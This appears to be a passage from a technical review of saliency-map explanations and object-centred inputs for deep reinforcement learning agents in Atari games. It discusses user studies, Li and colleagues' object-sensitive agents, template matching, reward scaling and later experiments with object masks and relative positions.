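Lewis and colleagues designed their rules around what people expect to hear. Their program gives priority to ghosts, then edible ghosts, cherries, pellets and dots, and considers only objects near Ms. Pac-Man. It treats approaching good objects and avoiding ghosts as the normal pattern, and puts moves that break this pattern in a separate class. The program writes lines such as "The Pac-Man moves up to eat the dot above her." People tend to prefer explanations that give a purpose, as this one does. But the map shows only that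 the dot raised the Q-value of going up, and the purpose comes from the rules of the game and the programmers' assumptions.

Many stretches of play matched none of the rules, so the researchers also trained a neural network to write the sentences. It received recent screens, Ms. Pac-Man's recent positions and an object saliency map. The network could cover more situations than the rules, but it was trained on the rule-based program's sentences, so it had no independent examples of correct explanations.

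The researchers then collected 150 online responses, in which people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Sentences from the rules averaged 5.11, against 4.89 for maps, and sentences from the network averaged 5.08, against 4.93 for maps. Both differences are statistically significant but small. People who rated a sentence also saw the screenshot and the map, so the result is that people were slightly more satisfied with a map that had a caption than with a map that didn't.

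In the laboratory, 17 new participants did the matching and prediction tasks with rule-based sentences in place of some of the maps. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the original 40 participants. This is a weak test because the new group was small and the researchers compared it with old data instead of randomly assigning people to groups. People liked the sentences, but the researchers found no other benefit.

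### Object saliency made chess players worse

Puri and colleagues tested maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each player tried to solve 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with a map from one of three methods. The methods were object saliency, the formula that Greydanus and colleagues used for their blur maps, and Puri and colleagues' own SARFA, which gives higher scores to objects that matter specifically to the chosen move.

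| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| blur method's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The text of the paper describes the object saliency maps as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took about 25 seconds longer. The paper gives no significance tests or margins of error, but a gap of 32 points is unlikely to be noise if each condition had close to a quarter of the 600 attempts.

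In chess, all three methods score whole pieces, so the large differences between them come from the scoring formula. This fits the earlier argument that a piece can have a large effect on a move's Q-value without being a reason to choose that move. A player who trusts the map will waste time on that piece. However, Puri and colleagues used their own implementation of object saliency, and the way they displayed positive and negative values could have made the maps more misleading than necessary.

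The task also differs from explaining an agent, because each map was a hint about a move the chess engine had already found. A good hint leads to the right answer whether or not the player learns anything about the engine. SARFA's success shows that a map can direct a skilled player's attention well, but it would take another experiment to show that the same player could then predict the engine's moves in new positions without a map.

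### Understanding an agent's strategy

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked people to describe how an agent makes its decisions in general. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent chooses which of four areas to attack. They divided 124 participants with no training in AI into four groups. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Reward bars split each Q-value into separate predictions for different kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones.

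The saliency maps are closely related to object saliency. To make them, the researchers removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, swapped a large object for a small one, changed a city into a fort or altered an object's health by 30%, then measured the change in the network's output. The agent's input consisted of separate layers for these properties, so they could make most of the changes without painting over a picture.

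Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also had a significant effect when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086, which is suggestive at best.

Prediction results were more erratic. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing the explanation, so they could benefit only from what they had learned earlier. No group improved over time. At three points, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. One participant in the control group correctly predicted an attack because the target had the least health, while participants with all the maps and bars tried to weigh everything they had seen.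 The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The group that gave the best descriptions was sometimes the worst at prediction, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether saliency maps add anything to well-chosen examples of play. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: the ordinary game score, a reward only for power pellets, and the game score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed 133 online participants short video summaries of each agent. The summaries used either states picked at random from play or states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks varied moments where the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best. Half the participants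 saw the videos with saliency maps laid over them.

Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

| Video summary | Saliency maps | Average score for picking objects | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| random states | no | 1.50 | 54% |
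| random states | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing better moments helped considerably, but adding maps to the videos made no significant difference. The closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65% for random states (p = 0.062). The maps did not make people more satisfied either. They may have improved written descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned the maps.

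These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores pixels instead of objects. Object saliency might be easier to follow, since viewers would not have to decide which object a green patch belongs to. But it would not solve the more basic problem Huber and colleagues describe, that people did not know what to conclude from the highlighted areas. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), dropped saliency maps and combined the summaries with reward decomposition, the technique behind Anderson and colleagues' bars.

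### Recognising the wrong goal or a faulty agent

People checking an agent often want to know whether it has learned the right goal. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating power pellets and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick the goal from these four. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each type had helped them understand.

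| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| predicted rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25%, so SARFA maps did not help people with this task. For all four goals, the most common answer from people who saw SARFA maps was wrong. They most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. However, a map of one decision is a poor way to show a long-term goal. Object saliency maps, which the study did not include, would have the same problem.

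The ratings were also a bad guide to what people had learned. People felt they understood the verbal descriptions about as well as the videos, but they were right only about half as often with the descriptions. With SARFA maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only about 24% of those answers were right.

Huber and colleagues saw a similar misreading in their pilot studies. An agent's saliency was spread over many areas because it had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought this agent was good because they assumed it was taking more into account. The same map might have helped an expert recognise a poorly trained agent. In the main study, 17 participants with AI expertise chose the better agent more often when they had maps, but that is far too few people to settle whether maps help experts.

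The best evidence from these studies on noticing an agent's faults favours explanations other than saliency maps. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' study had a flaw in its value estimates, which included heavy penalties for attacking its friends even though it never attacked them when it had another option. It had learned these penalties by sometimes attacking friends at random during training. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars.

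In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could identify a flawed agent playing Space Invaders. They trained a generative network to alter a screen slightly so that the agent would choose a different action. In one example, removing an enemy changes the move from "left and shoot" to "right". People without machine learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent with these images than with similar real screens or no explanation. Like object saliency, the method can show that one enemy matters, but viewers see which action the agent would take instead and don't have to interpret a shade of grey.

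Iyer and colleagues suggested that object saliency would be most useful when an agent makes an obvious mistake, such as walking into a ghost, but their experiment did not test this. Greydanus and colleagues had already used saliency maps to trace an agent's poor play in Ms. Pac-Man to a missing penalty for being caught. To test the suggestion, an experimenter could easily train one agent with the penalty and one without, then see whether object saliency maps help people tell them apart.

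## How does an object-sensitive agent take in objects, and does it play better?

An object-sensitive agent receives the ordinary screen image plus one extra layer for each type of object, marking where those objects are. Li and colleagues trained object-sensitive agents on five Atari games, and these agents outscored ordinary ones in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the margins are small, and Li and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. The evidence for a benefit is therefore reasonable in Ms. Pac-Man but weak in most of the other games. However, a later experiment on Frostbite, with ten agents per condition, also found a gain.

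### Finding objects with templates

Before the network runs, a program has to find the objects by matching hand-made templates to the screen. Li and colleagues use a function from OpenCV, a free library of computer vision programs. As Huamán explains in *Template Matching*, the function moves the template one pixel at a time and scores the fit at each position. Li and colleagues considered three scores and chose the normalised correlation coefficient:

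R(x,y) = Σ T′(i,j) · I′(x+i, y+j) / √[ Σ T′(i,j)² · Σ I′(x+i, y+j)² ]

The sums run over all pixels (i,j) of the template. T′ is the template with its average brightness subtracted from every pixel, and I′ is the patch of screen under the template after the same subtraction. R is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an exact negative.

As a small example with invented numbers, take a template of three pixels in a row with brightness 0, 90 and 0.

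| Patch of screen | Brightness | After subtracting the average | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| same sprite, dimmer | 0, 45, 0 | −15, 30, −15 | 1 |
| same sprite, lighter background | 20, 110, 20 | −30, 60, −30 | 1 |
| edge of a wall | 0, 90, 90 | −60, 30, 30 | 0.5 |

After the subtraction, the template becomes −30, 60, −30. For the wall, the top of the fraction is 1,800 + 1,800 − 900 = 2,700 and the bottom is 5,400, which gives 0.5. Without the subtraction and the division, bright areas would score highest. Multiplying the pixels and adding the products gives 8,100 for an exact copy of the sprite but 18,000 for a blank wall of brightness 200.

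Because the matching ignores brightness, an edible ghost with the same outline as an ordinary one would match the same template on a grey image, so the program needs colour to tell them apart. The formula in the 2017 paper squares each product, which would give a photographic negative of the ghost a high score. This is presumably a misprint, since Li and colleagues used OpenCV's own implementation.

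Huamán's example program keeps only the best match. A maze with several ghosts and over a hundred dots needs a cutoff instead, and every position that scores above it counts as an object. Li and colleagues don't give their cutoff, but their results suggest a strict one. They labelled the objects in 100 random frames from each game and compared the labels with the program's matches. Precision was 1 in every game, meaning every match was a real object, so the object layers rarely, if ever, show a ghost that isn't there. Recall, the share of real objects that the program found, ranged from 0.88 in Riverraid to 0.96 in Freeway and Bank Heist, so the layers sometimes omit a ghost.

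### From the screen to the Q-values

Each type of object gets its own channel, a layer that holds 1 at every pixel belonging to an object of that type and 0 elsewhere. If a row of seven pixels has a ghost on pixels 3 and 4 and a dot on pixel 6, the ghost channel is 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 and the dot channel is 0 0 0 0 0 1 0. Ghosts share one channel, so it doesn't distinguish one ghost from another. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent receives six object channels along with the image's red, green and blue channels.

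A convolutional filter covers a small window across all the input channels. An ordinary agent needs several network layers to combine edges into an object such as a ghost. With a ghost channel in the input, a single weight is enough to respond to a ghost, so the network can treat ghosts and dots differently from the first layer.

The stacked layers then pass through this network:

1. 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, then max pooling
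2. 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, then max pooling
3. 64 filters of 4 × 4 pixels, then max pooling
4. 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels
5. a fully connected layer of 512 units
6. the output layer

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. The filters move one pixel at a time, whereas Mnih and colleagues' first filters were 8 × 8 and moved four pixels at a time. Li and colleagues chose this design because it performed better, and they used it for the ordinary agents too. The six extra channels in Ms. Pac-Man add 25 × 6 × 32 = 4,800 weights, all in the first layer, so the object-sensitive agent is hardly any larger.

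DQN's output layer has one unit per action. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which are the eight joystick directions and pressing nothing. The researchers also used A3C, an actor-critic method in which several copies of the agent play in parallel. Its network ends in a policy layer with one unit per action and a value layer with a single unit.

The input includes images of the last four frames, but object channels for only the newest. Li and colleagues don't explain why. They may have thought more channels unnecessary, since the four images already show movement and covering every frame in Ms. Pac-Man would take 24 channels instead of six. As a result, the ghost channel shows where a ghost is but not which way it is heading. To work out the direction, the network still has to recognise the ghost in the older images without help from the object channels.

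### Keeping a ghost's reward apart from a dot's

Separate channels are of limited use if the rewards don't distinguish between objects. Li and colleagues therefore scale rewards by the largest one in the game instead of clipping them to ±1. Mnih and colleagues had clipped rewards so that the same learning rate would work across games, but acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable, since the agent cannot tell 1 point from 1,000. The table applies both methods to the Ms. Pac-Man point values given in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020), taking the fourth ghost in a row as the largest reward.

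| Event | Points | Clipped | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| eating a dot | 10 | 1 | 0.006 |
| eating a power pellet | 50 | 1 | 0.031 |
| catching the first ghost | 200 | 1 | 0.125 |
| catching the fourth ghost | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |

Clipping rewards affects how an agent plays. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, found that a double DQN agent with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets in Ms. Pac-Man. When they removed the clipping and rescaled the learning targets automatically, the agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, however, the agent with full rewards went straight for the valuable mothership and scored lower than the agent with clipped rewards, which shot at anything that moved.

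Dividing by a fixed maximum also makes common rewards tiny. On this scale, 150 dots are worth less than the fourth ghost, so a small error in the network's estimates could easily hide the value of a dot.

A more serious problem for the comparison of agents is that Li and colleagues don't make clear whether the ordinary agents also learned from scaled rewards. If those agents still learned from clipped rewards, some of the gain in Ms. Pac-Man could come from the scaled rewards instead of the object channels.

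### The scores

Li and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million frames and averaged its score over 50 plays. Each cell gives the ordinary agent's score first and the object-sensitive agent's second.

| Algorithm | Freeway (2 object types) | Space Invaders (3) | Bank Heist (3) | Riverraid (4) | Ms. Pac-Man (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 26.9 / 27.1 | 1,537 / 1,528 | 183 / 193 | 5,418 / 5,823 | 1,503 / 1,593 |
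| Double DQN | 29.3 / 29.6 | 2,567 / 2,585 | 987 / 978 | 10,324 / 10,613 | 2,029 / 2,453 |
| Dueling network | 21.5 / 21.8 | 5,893 / 5,923 | 1,056 / 1,098 | 16,983 / 18,752 | 1,614 / 1,827 |
| A3C | 30.3 / 30.7 | 23,242 / 24,027 | 956 / 1,023 | 12,312 / 13,215 | 617 / 829 |

The object-sensitive agent does worse in two cases, Space Invaders with DQN and Bank Heist with double DQN, both times by less than 1%. Iyer and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2018 that all the object-sensitive methods did better. Li and colleagues make the same claim in one part of their paper, but in their results they correctly write that the methods did better in most of the games.

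The choice of algorithm usually affects the score far more than adding object channels does. In Riverraid, switching from DQN to the dueling network roughly triples the score, while adding the channels to either raises it by 7% to 10%. In Space Invaders, three of the four differences are below 1%.

Differences this small could easily come from chance in training, since the network starts with random weights and the agent explores partly at random. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) trained five DQN agents per game, also for 10 million frames. The standard deviation between agents was 2.5% of the average score in Ms. Pac-Man, 4% in River Raid, 7% in Space Invaders and 20% in Bank Heist. These figures are only a rough guide because the set-up was different (for example, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action). Judging by them, the gains of 6% to 34% in Ms.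 Pac-Man are probably real, those in River Raid may be, and those in Space Invaders and Bank Heist could be noise.

Averaging over 50 plays doesn't solve this, because it evens out luck in playing but not in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents on a simulated running task with identical settings but different random seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the random seeds were different.

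An average can also describe a single trained agent poorly. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, ran each of their agents through 100 games. Their actor-critic agents for the game Q*bert tended to do either well or badly, so the average score of about 2,425 was one of the least common.

The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single margin. If the channels made no difference, 18 or more wins out of 20 would happen about once in 5,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the pairings are independent and that the researchers didn't select which runs to report. If the rewards also differed, it can't separate their effect from that of the channels.

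### A repeat on Frostbite, and whether more types help more

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a cleaner test of the same kind of input. They trained Rainbow agents on Frostbite with eight object masks (another name for object channels) for each of the last four frames. They trained ten agents per condition and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table shows scores after the equivalent of seven days of human play.

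| Input | Mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| screen only | 9,748 | 1,652 |
| screen and one mask for all moving objects | 13,169 | 1,209 |
| screen and eight separate masks | 14,277 | 1,282 |
| eight separate masks only | 14,698 | 2,038 |

Adding the eight masks to the screen raised the average score by 46%, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The network's size doesn't explain the gain, since an ordinary agent with enough extra filters to give it about as many weights did no better than before. But the masks gave no early advantage. After the first day's worth of play, agents with the screen and eight masks scored 2,352, while agents with only the screen scored 2,443.

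Li and colleagues suggested that Ms. Pac-Man gained much more than Freeway because it has more types of object. Their scores fit this rather well. Averaged over the four algorithms, the gain is about 1% in Freeway and Space Invaders, 4% in Bank Heist, 7% in Riverraid and 19% in Ms. Pac-Man. But the five games differ in many other ways. Freeway also leaves little room for improvement, since even after 200 million frames the DQN agents in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reached an average score of only 33.

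A fairer test varies the number of channels within one game, as Davidson and Lake did. About three quarters of the gain in Frostbite came from a single mask that marked all moving objects without distinguishing their types. The remaining quarter, about 1,100 points, is smaller than the standard error of either average, though Davidson and Lake attribute it to separating the types. The network may therefore benefit more from information about objects' locations than about their types.

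They also tested trained agents with one mask at a time set to zero. Scores collapsed without the masks for the player, the land, the ice or the igloo, even when the agent could still see all of these in the image. The agents relied on the masks and didn't fall back on the pixels. A template matcher that misses 4% to 12% of objects could therefore cause mistakes in play, although an agent trained with such misses may learn to cope with them. Among agents that received only masks, however, removing the one for edible fish raised the median score, perhaps because the agents then stopped chasing bonus points and finished more levels.

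### Where the two agents disagreed

Li and colleagues also sampled 1,000 states from a person's play of Ms. Pac-Man and gave them to the ordinary and object-sensitive double DQN agents, the best-scoring pair for that game. The two agents chose the same action in 98% of the states.

This level of agreement is remarkably high for two agents trained separately on different inputs. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a double DQN agent's preferred action changes in about 9% of states after a single update of its weights. The two agents therefore chose the same action more often than a single agent typically does before and after one update. Some of the nine joystick options have the same effect in a corridor, so even two agents with identical plans could easily choose different ones. The sampled states may have been unusually easy, but the paper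 that compared the two agents doesn't explain the result.

Two agents can agree on most decisions and still differ by 21% in score. If disagreements came at random, two agents starting from the same position would have a 50% chance of choosing different actions within about 35 decisions, and an agent can lose a life through one wrong turn.

The examples come from the remaining 2%, about 20 states. In the main example, a ghost was just to the left of Ms. Pac-Man, and the human player went right to escape. The ordinary agent chose left, and its object saliency map highlighted a dot on that side but not the ghost. The object-sensitive agent chose right, and its map highlighted the ghost. Li and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agent failed to notice the ghost and the object-sensitive agent recognised it.

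That may be correct, but the two maps are not directly comparable because each explains its own agent's choice. One shows how objects affect the value of going left, and the other shows how they affect the value of going right. Comparing both maps for the same action would be fairer.

The method of erasing the ghost could also favour the object-sensitive agent. If the researchers erased the ghost only from the newest frame, it would remain in the three older images for both agents but disappear from the object-sensitive agent's ghost channel. The ghost could then get a larger saliency value for that agent even if both agents avoided ghosts equally.

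The other two examples are less dramatic. In one, the ghost is below Ms. Pac-Man. The ordinary agent goes right towards some dots, while the object-sensitive agent goes up towards others. Li and colleagues consider both moves reasonable. In the last, Ms. Pac-Man is in the upper right corner, where a passage leads off the screen and back in on the left. The ordinary agent goes down, and its map highlights distant ghosts and dots. The object-sensitive agent goes right, and its map highlights dots at both edges of the screen, which the researchers take as a sign that it has learned how the passage works.

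Three selected cases are enough to show that such disagreements exist and to suggest what to test, but not to establish that ordinary agents generally overlook ghosts or that this explains their lower score. There were only about 20 disagreements, so the researchers could have described them all and counted how many involved a ghost. They could also have placed a ghost beside Ms. Pac-Man in many positions and counted how often each agent moved away.

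Object saliency maps don't require object channels, since half of the maps in the case study come from an ordinary double DQN agent without them. An ordinary agent needs an object recogniser only to produce a map, whereas an object-sensitive agent needs one for every move.

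## Which other object-centred inputs have been tried, and what does each lose?

Researchers have blanked out everything except the objects, reduced the objects to plain boxes, and replaced the whole image with a list of coordinates. Removing the background and the objects' appearance usually doesn't make an agent much worse at the game it trained on, and it makes the agent far better at Ms. Pac-Man. Agents given lists of coordinates have mostly done worse than agents given images, but a 2026 experiment suggests that much of this is due to how the lists express position.

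The most useful comparison is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025). They trained the same kind of agent on six inputs: plain pixels, an object vector (a list of object properties), and four versions of a masked image, which they collectively call OCCAM.

### One frame, six inputs

In an example frame, Ms. Pac-Man stands at a junction, with a red ghost to her left and a blue, edible ghost to her right. The first input in the table keeps the most of this frame.

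| Input | What the network receives | Appearance | Type of object | Maze walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain pixels | the whole screen in grey | yes | only through appearance | yes |
| object masks | the objects on a blank background | yes | only through appearance | no |
| planes | one layer of filled boxes per type | no | yes | no |
| class masks | one layer of boxes, shaded by type | no | yes | no |
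| binary masks | one layer of white boxes | no | no | no |
| object vector | a list of numbers | only if listed | yes | no |

Plain pixels are the usual DQN input of four small grey frames, so even this input reduces the ghosts' colours to shades of grey. Object masks start from the same grey frames and blank out everything outside a box around each object.

Planes keep the ghosts' positions and the fact that they are ghosts. If the program that supplies the types has a single type for all ghosts, edible ghosts look identical to the others. Class masks put the same information into one layer, so where two boxes overlap, one hides part of the other. Binary masks show the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man only as white boxes of similar size, so the network has to tell them apart by how they move over four frames.

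The object vector holds positions and sizes from the last two frames, plus properties such as colour or orientation if someone specifies them.

In Skiing, the direction the skier faces determines where the skier goes next. A white box doesn't show that direction, but it drifts left when the skier points left, so the network can recover the direction from the last few frames.

### Scores on the unmodified games

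Blüml and colleagues trained their agents with the actor-critic method PPO on 12 Atari games, for 40 million frames each. They trained three agents for each combination of input and game, and each agent then played 10 times. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Planes | Class masks | Binary masks | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
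| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 526 | 449 | 520 | 199 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,274 | 1,300 | 1,330 | – |
| Bowling | 67 | 66 | 63 | 69 | 63 | 62 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 380 | 271 | 360 | 49 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 47 | 49 | 52 | 47 | 63 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 7,188 | 4,549 | 4,833 | 1,697 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
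| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 7,954 | 8,160 | 8,077 | 3,934 |
| Skiing | −3,204 | −3,235 | −3,206 | −3,201 | −3,264 | – |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 988 | 802 | 912 | 378 |

Agents score higher with planes than with pixels in eight games and lower in three, but most of the differences are small. The clear gains are in Ms. Pac-Man, where planes more than double the score, and in Space Invaders and Breakout. With only three trained agents per cell, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

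The scores also depend on whether the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. This happened a quarter of the time during training, but it was switched off in the tests for this table. With it left on, planes scored 1,557 in Space Invaders and pixels 745, while object masks fell to 688 and class masks to 554. Only planes and binary masks stayed ahead of pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, all four masked inputs still beat pixels, so those agents were not just replaying a fixed sequence of moves.

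Agents do surprisingly well in Ms. Pac-Man without seeing the walls. They trained in a single maze, so they could learn where the walls were by running into them, but that knowledge no longer helps when the maze changes. The same applies to the banks in River Raid.

In Skiing, all five image-like inputs score within 2% of each other, but this is weak evidence that agents can do without the skier's orientation. The researchers replaced the game's reward during training because agents struggle to learn from it, and their version subtracted points for turning away from one fixed orientation. An agent that earns more for holding a particular course has less need to see which way the skier is facing.

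The Frostbite scores are almost no help in comparing the inputs, because none of the PPO agents in the table scored more than 65 points. DQN agents in the same study scored 2,409 from plain pixels, and they also beat every PPO agent in the table at Space Invaders (1,035) and River Raid (8,987). As in the earlier experiments with object channels, the choice of algorithm can matter more than the input.

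Agents also take longer to train on planes, and the time grows with the number of object types. Training took 6 to 10 hours per game on a fast graphics card, compared with 2 to 4 hours for the other image-like inputs and under 2 hours for the vector.

### Planes and the object channels of 2017

Planes are nearly the same as the object channels of Li and colleagues. The main difference is that planes replace the image, while their 2017 agents received the channels in addition to it. Planes also cover four frames instead of only the newest, and they fill the whole box around an object instead of its exact outline.

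Blüml and colleagues trace the idea to chess programs, which give each type of piece its own layer, and to Davidson and Lake's object masks for Frostbite. Neither Blüml and colleagues' 2025 paper nor Davidson and Lake's cites Li and colleagues or Iyer and colleagues, so researchers seem to have arrived at this design more than once.

*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), a later journal version, is even closer to the original because it uses the name "object channels" and also combines the channels with raw pixels. It reports that agents given both learn from less experience than agents given pixels alone.

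Adding the image back may not restore much, since the Frostbite agents relied on their masks even when they also had the image. Davidson and Lake tested this further by editing a Frostbite frame to surround the player with animals, which never happens in normal play. They used edible fish, dangerous crabs, and aliens copied from Space Invaders that they marked in either the fish mask or the crab mask. Agents with only pixels lowered their estimate of future reward in every case, even when fish surrounded the player. Agents with eight separate masks raised it for fish and lowered it for crabs. They treated the aliens as fish or crabs depending on which mask marked them, although the image also showed the alien sprites.

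This is impressive generalisation, but a wrong label would mislead the agent just as thoroughly. The test also shows a benefit of separating object types that barely showed in the game scores. Agents with one mask for all moving objects differed significantly from agents with eight masks when fish, or aliens marked as fish, surrounded the player.

The masks also helped when the background changed, because an object's mask doesn't depend on what is behind it. At a later stage of Frostbite the background turns dark, and the pixel agents failed to recognise that a finished igloo was about to end the level, although the igloo looked the same as before.

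Giving agents information about what the objects were was not enough in a harder test. Davidson and Lake put the player on a single piece of ice among crabs and added more ice, which led to safety in one version and nowhere in two others. Some agents valued the escape route slightly more than certain death, but only one of the comparisons was statistically significant.

### Object vectors, and where to measure from

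The vector input did worse than pixels in seven of the ten games Blüml and colleagues tested. They blame excessive compression, which they say removes the spatial relations between objects. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting two objects' coordinates gives the distance between them.

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) trained PPO agents on the positions of moving objects in eight games. These agents did at least about as well as agents trained on pixels.

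Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different explanation. Object vectors normally give positions from a fixed corner of the screen, but the right move usually depends on where objects are relative to the player. In the game Asterix, suppose the player is at (row 1, column 0) and a cauldron worth collecting is at (1, 5). Later the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). The right move is the same, but all four numbers have changed, so the network has to learn the response again. Measured from the player, the cauldron is at (0, 5) both times.

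Their method measures everything from one chosen object, the anchor:

Δp = R(p − p_anchor), Δv = R(v − v_anchor)

Here p is an object's position, v is its velocity, and R rotates the axes to match the direction the anchor is facing. In the Atari games, R leaves the axes unchanged because the player is treated as having no direction. The calculation adds no parameters for the network to learn.

The researchers compared a convolutional network that takes pixels with a simple fully connected network and a transformer that both take object vectors. The transformer compares every object with every other and accepts them in any order. They trained five agents of each kind on 13 Atari games, again for 40 million frames. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player.

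| Network and input | Score | Loss when the screen shifts | Loss on altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional, pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| fully connected, absolute positions | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| fully connected, relative positions | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

Relative positions raised both networks from below the pixel agent to above it, which is strong evidence that the old format had limited the performance of vector inputs. The transformer gained more, but most of its gain came from a few games, such as Asterix. Shifting the screen moves every object by the same amount, which leaves relative positions unchanged by construction, so the small losses on shifted screens are just variation between test games.

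The gains were even larger in simulated table football, with the ball as the anchor. Playing against the same network with relative positions, the transformer with absolute positions scored only 73 of the 50,000 goals.

Relative positions discard the anchor's place on the screen. Derstroff and colleagues found that this rarely matters because most of their games contain fixed objects that can serve as landmarks. A maze could be harder if the vector leaves out the walls, because the agent then has to work out which corridor it is in from whatever fixed objects remain.

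Someone also has to choose the anchor, and a bad choice removes the benefit. The test was a game of tag in which the player tries to catch one target among distracting objects. Agents made 22.4 catches per game when positions were measured from the player and 20.7 when they were measured from the target. They made only 0.7 with a distracting object as the anchor, 1.4 with a fixed landmark, and 1.8 with absolute positions. All the experiments assume that a program finds every object perfectly.

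### Reading objects from memory, colour or motion

Most of these experiments do not detect objects the way a robot would have to. Blüml et al. and Derstroff et al. both used OCAtari, which can read objects directly from the game's memory.

The console's 128 bytes of memory include the position of every ghost. To find those bytes, Delfosse and colleagues let agents play, tracked the objects by colour, and looked for bytes that changed along with each object's position. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched how the screen changed. Someone has to do this work for every game, and Delfosse and colleagues had covered 44 games at the time of the paper.

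OCAtari can also find objects by colour, as Davidson and Lake did in Frostbite. This works because Atari sprites use a few fixed colours, but it sometimes needs extra rules. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, so the program also has to check where on the screen the colour appears. Finding objects by colour is also about 50 times slower than reading them from memory.

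Memory can also contain information that the screen doesn't show. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and the memory method tracks them even while they are invisible. An agent that gets its objects from memory may therefore have more information than one that gets only the screen, which could explain part of its advantage.

People still decide what counts as an object. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small things the player can interact with, and treat the maze as background. They warn that agents may therefore have trouble learning the maze's structure. JAXAtari rewrites the games in JAX, a programming library that runs on graphics cards, so that the objects are ordinary variables in the program. This assumes that the rewritten games behave like the originals.

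Agnew and Domingos (2020), in *Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning*, need no access to memory and no list of colours. They define an object as something that behaves consistently. Their program first cuts each frame into too many pieces, using the segmentation algorithm that Sundar used for saliency maps, and links matching pieces across frames. It then learns to predict how the pieces move, what reward comes next and how much reward will follow in the long run. Next, it picks two pieces at random, treats them as one object and learns the predictions again. The merge stands if it reduces the total error:

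O = E_motion + E_reward + E_value

This can join two pieces that look nothing alike, such as a figure before and after it turns around. The reward and value terms also discourage distinctions that don't affect the score.

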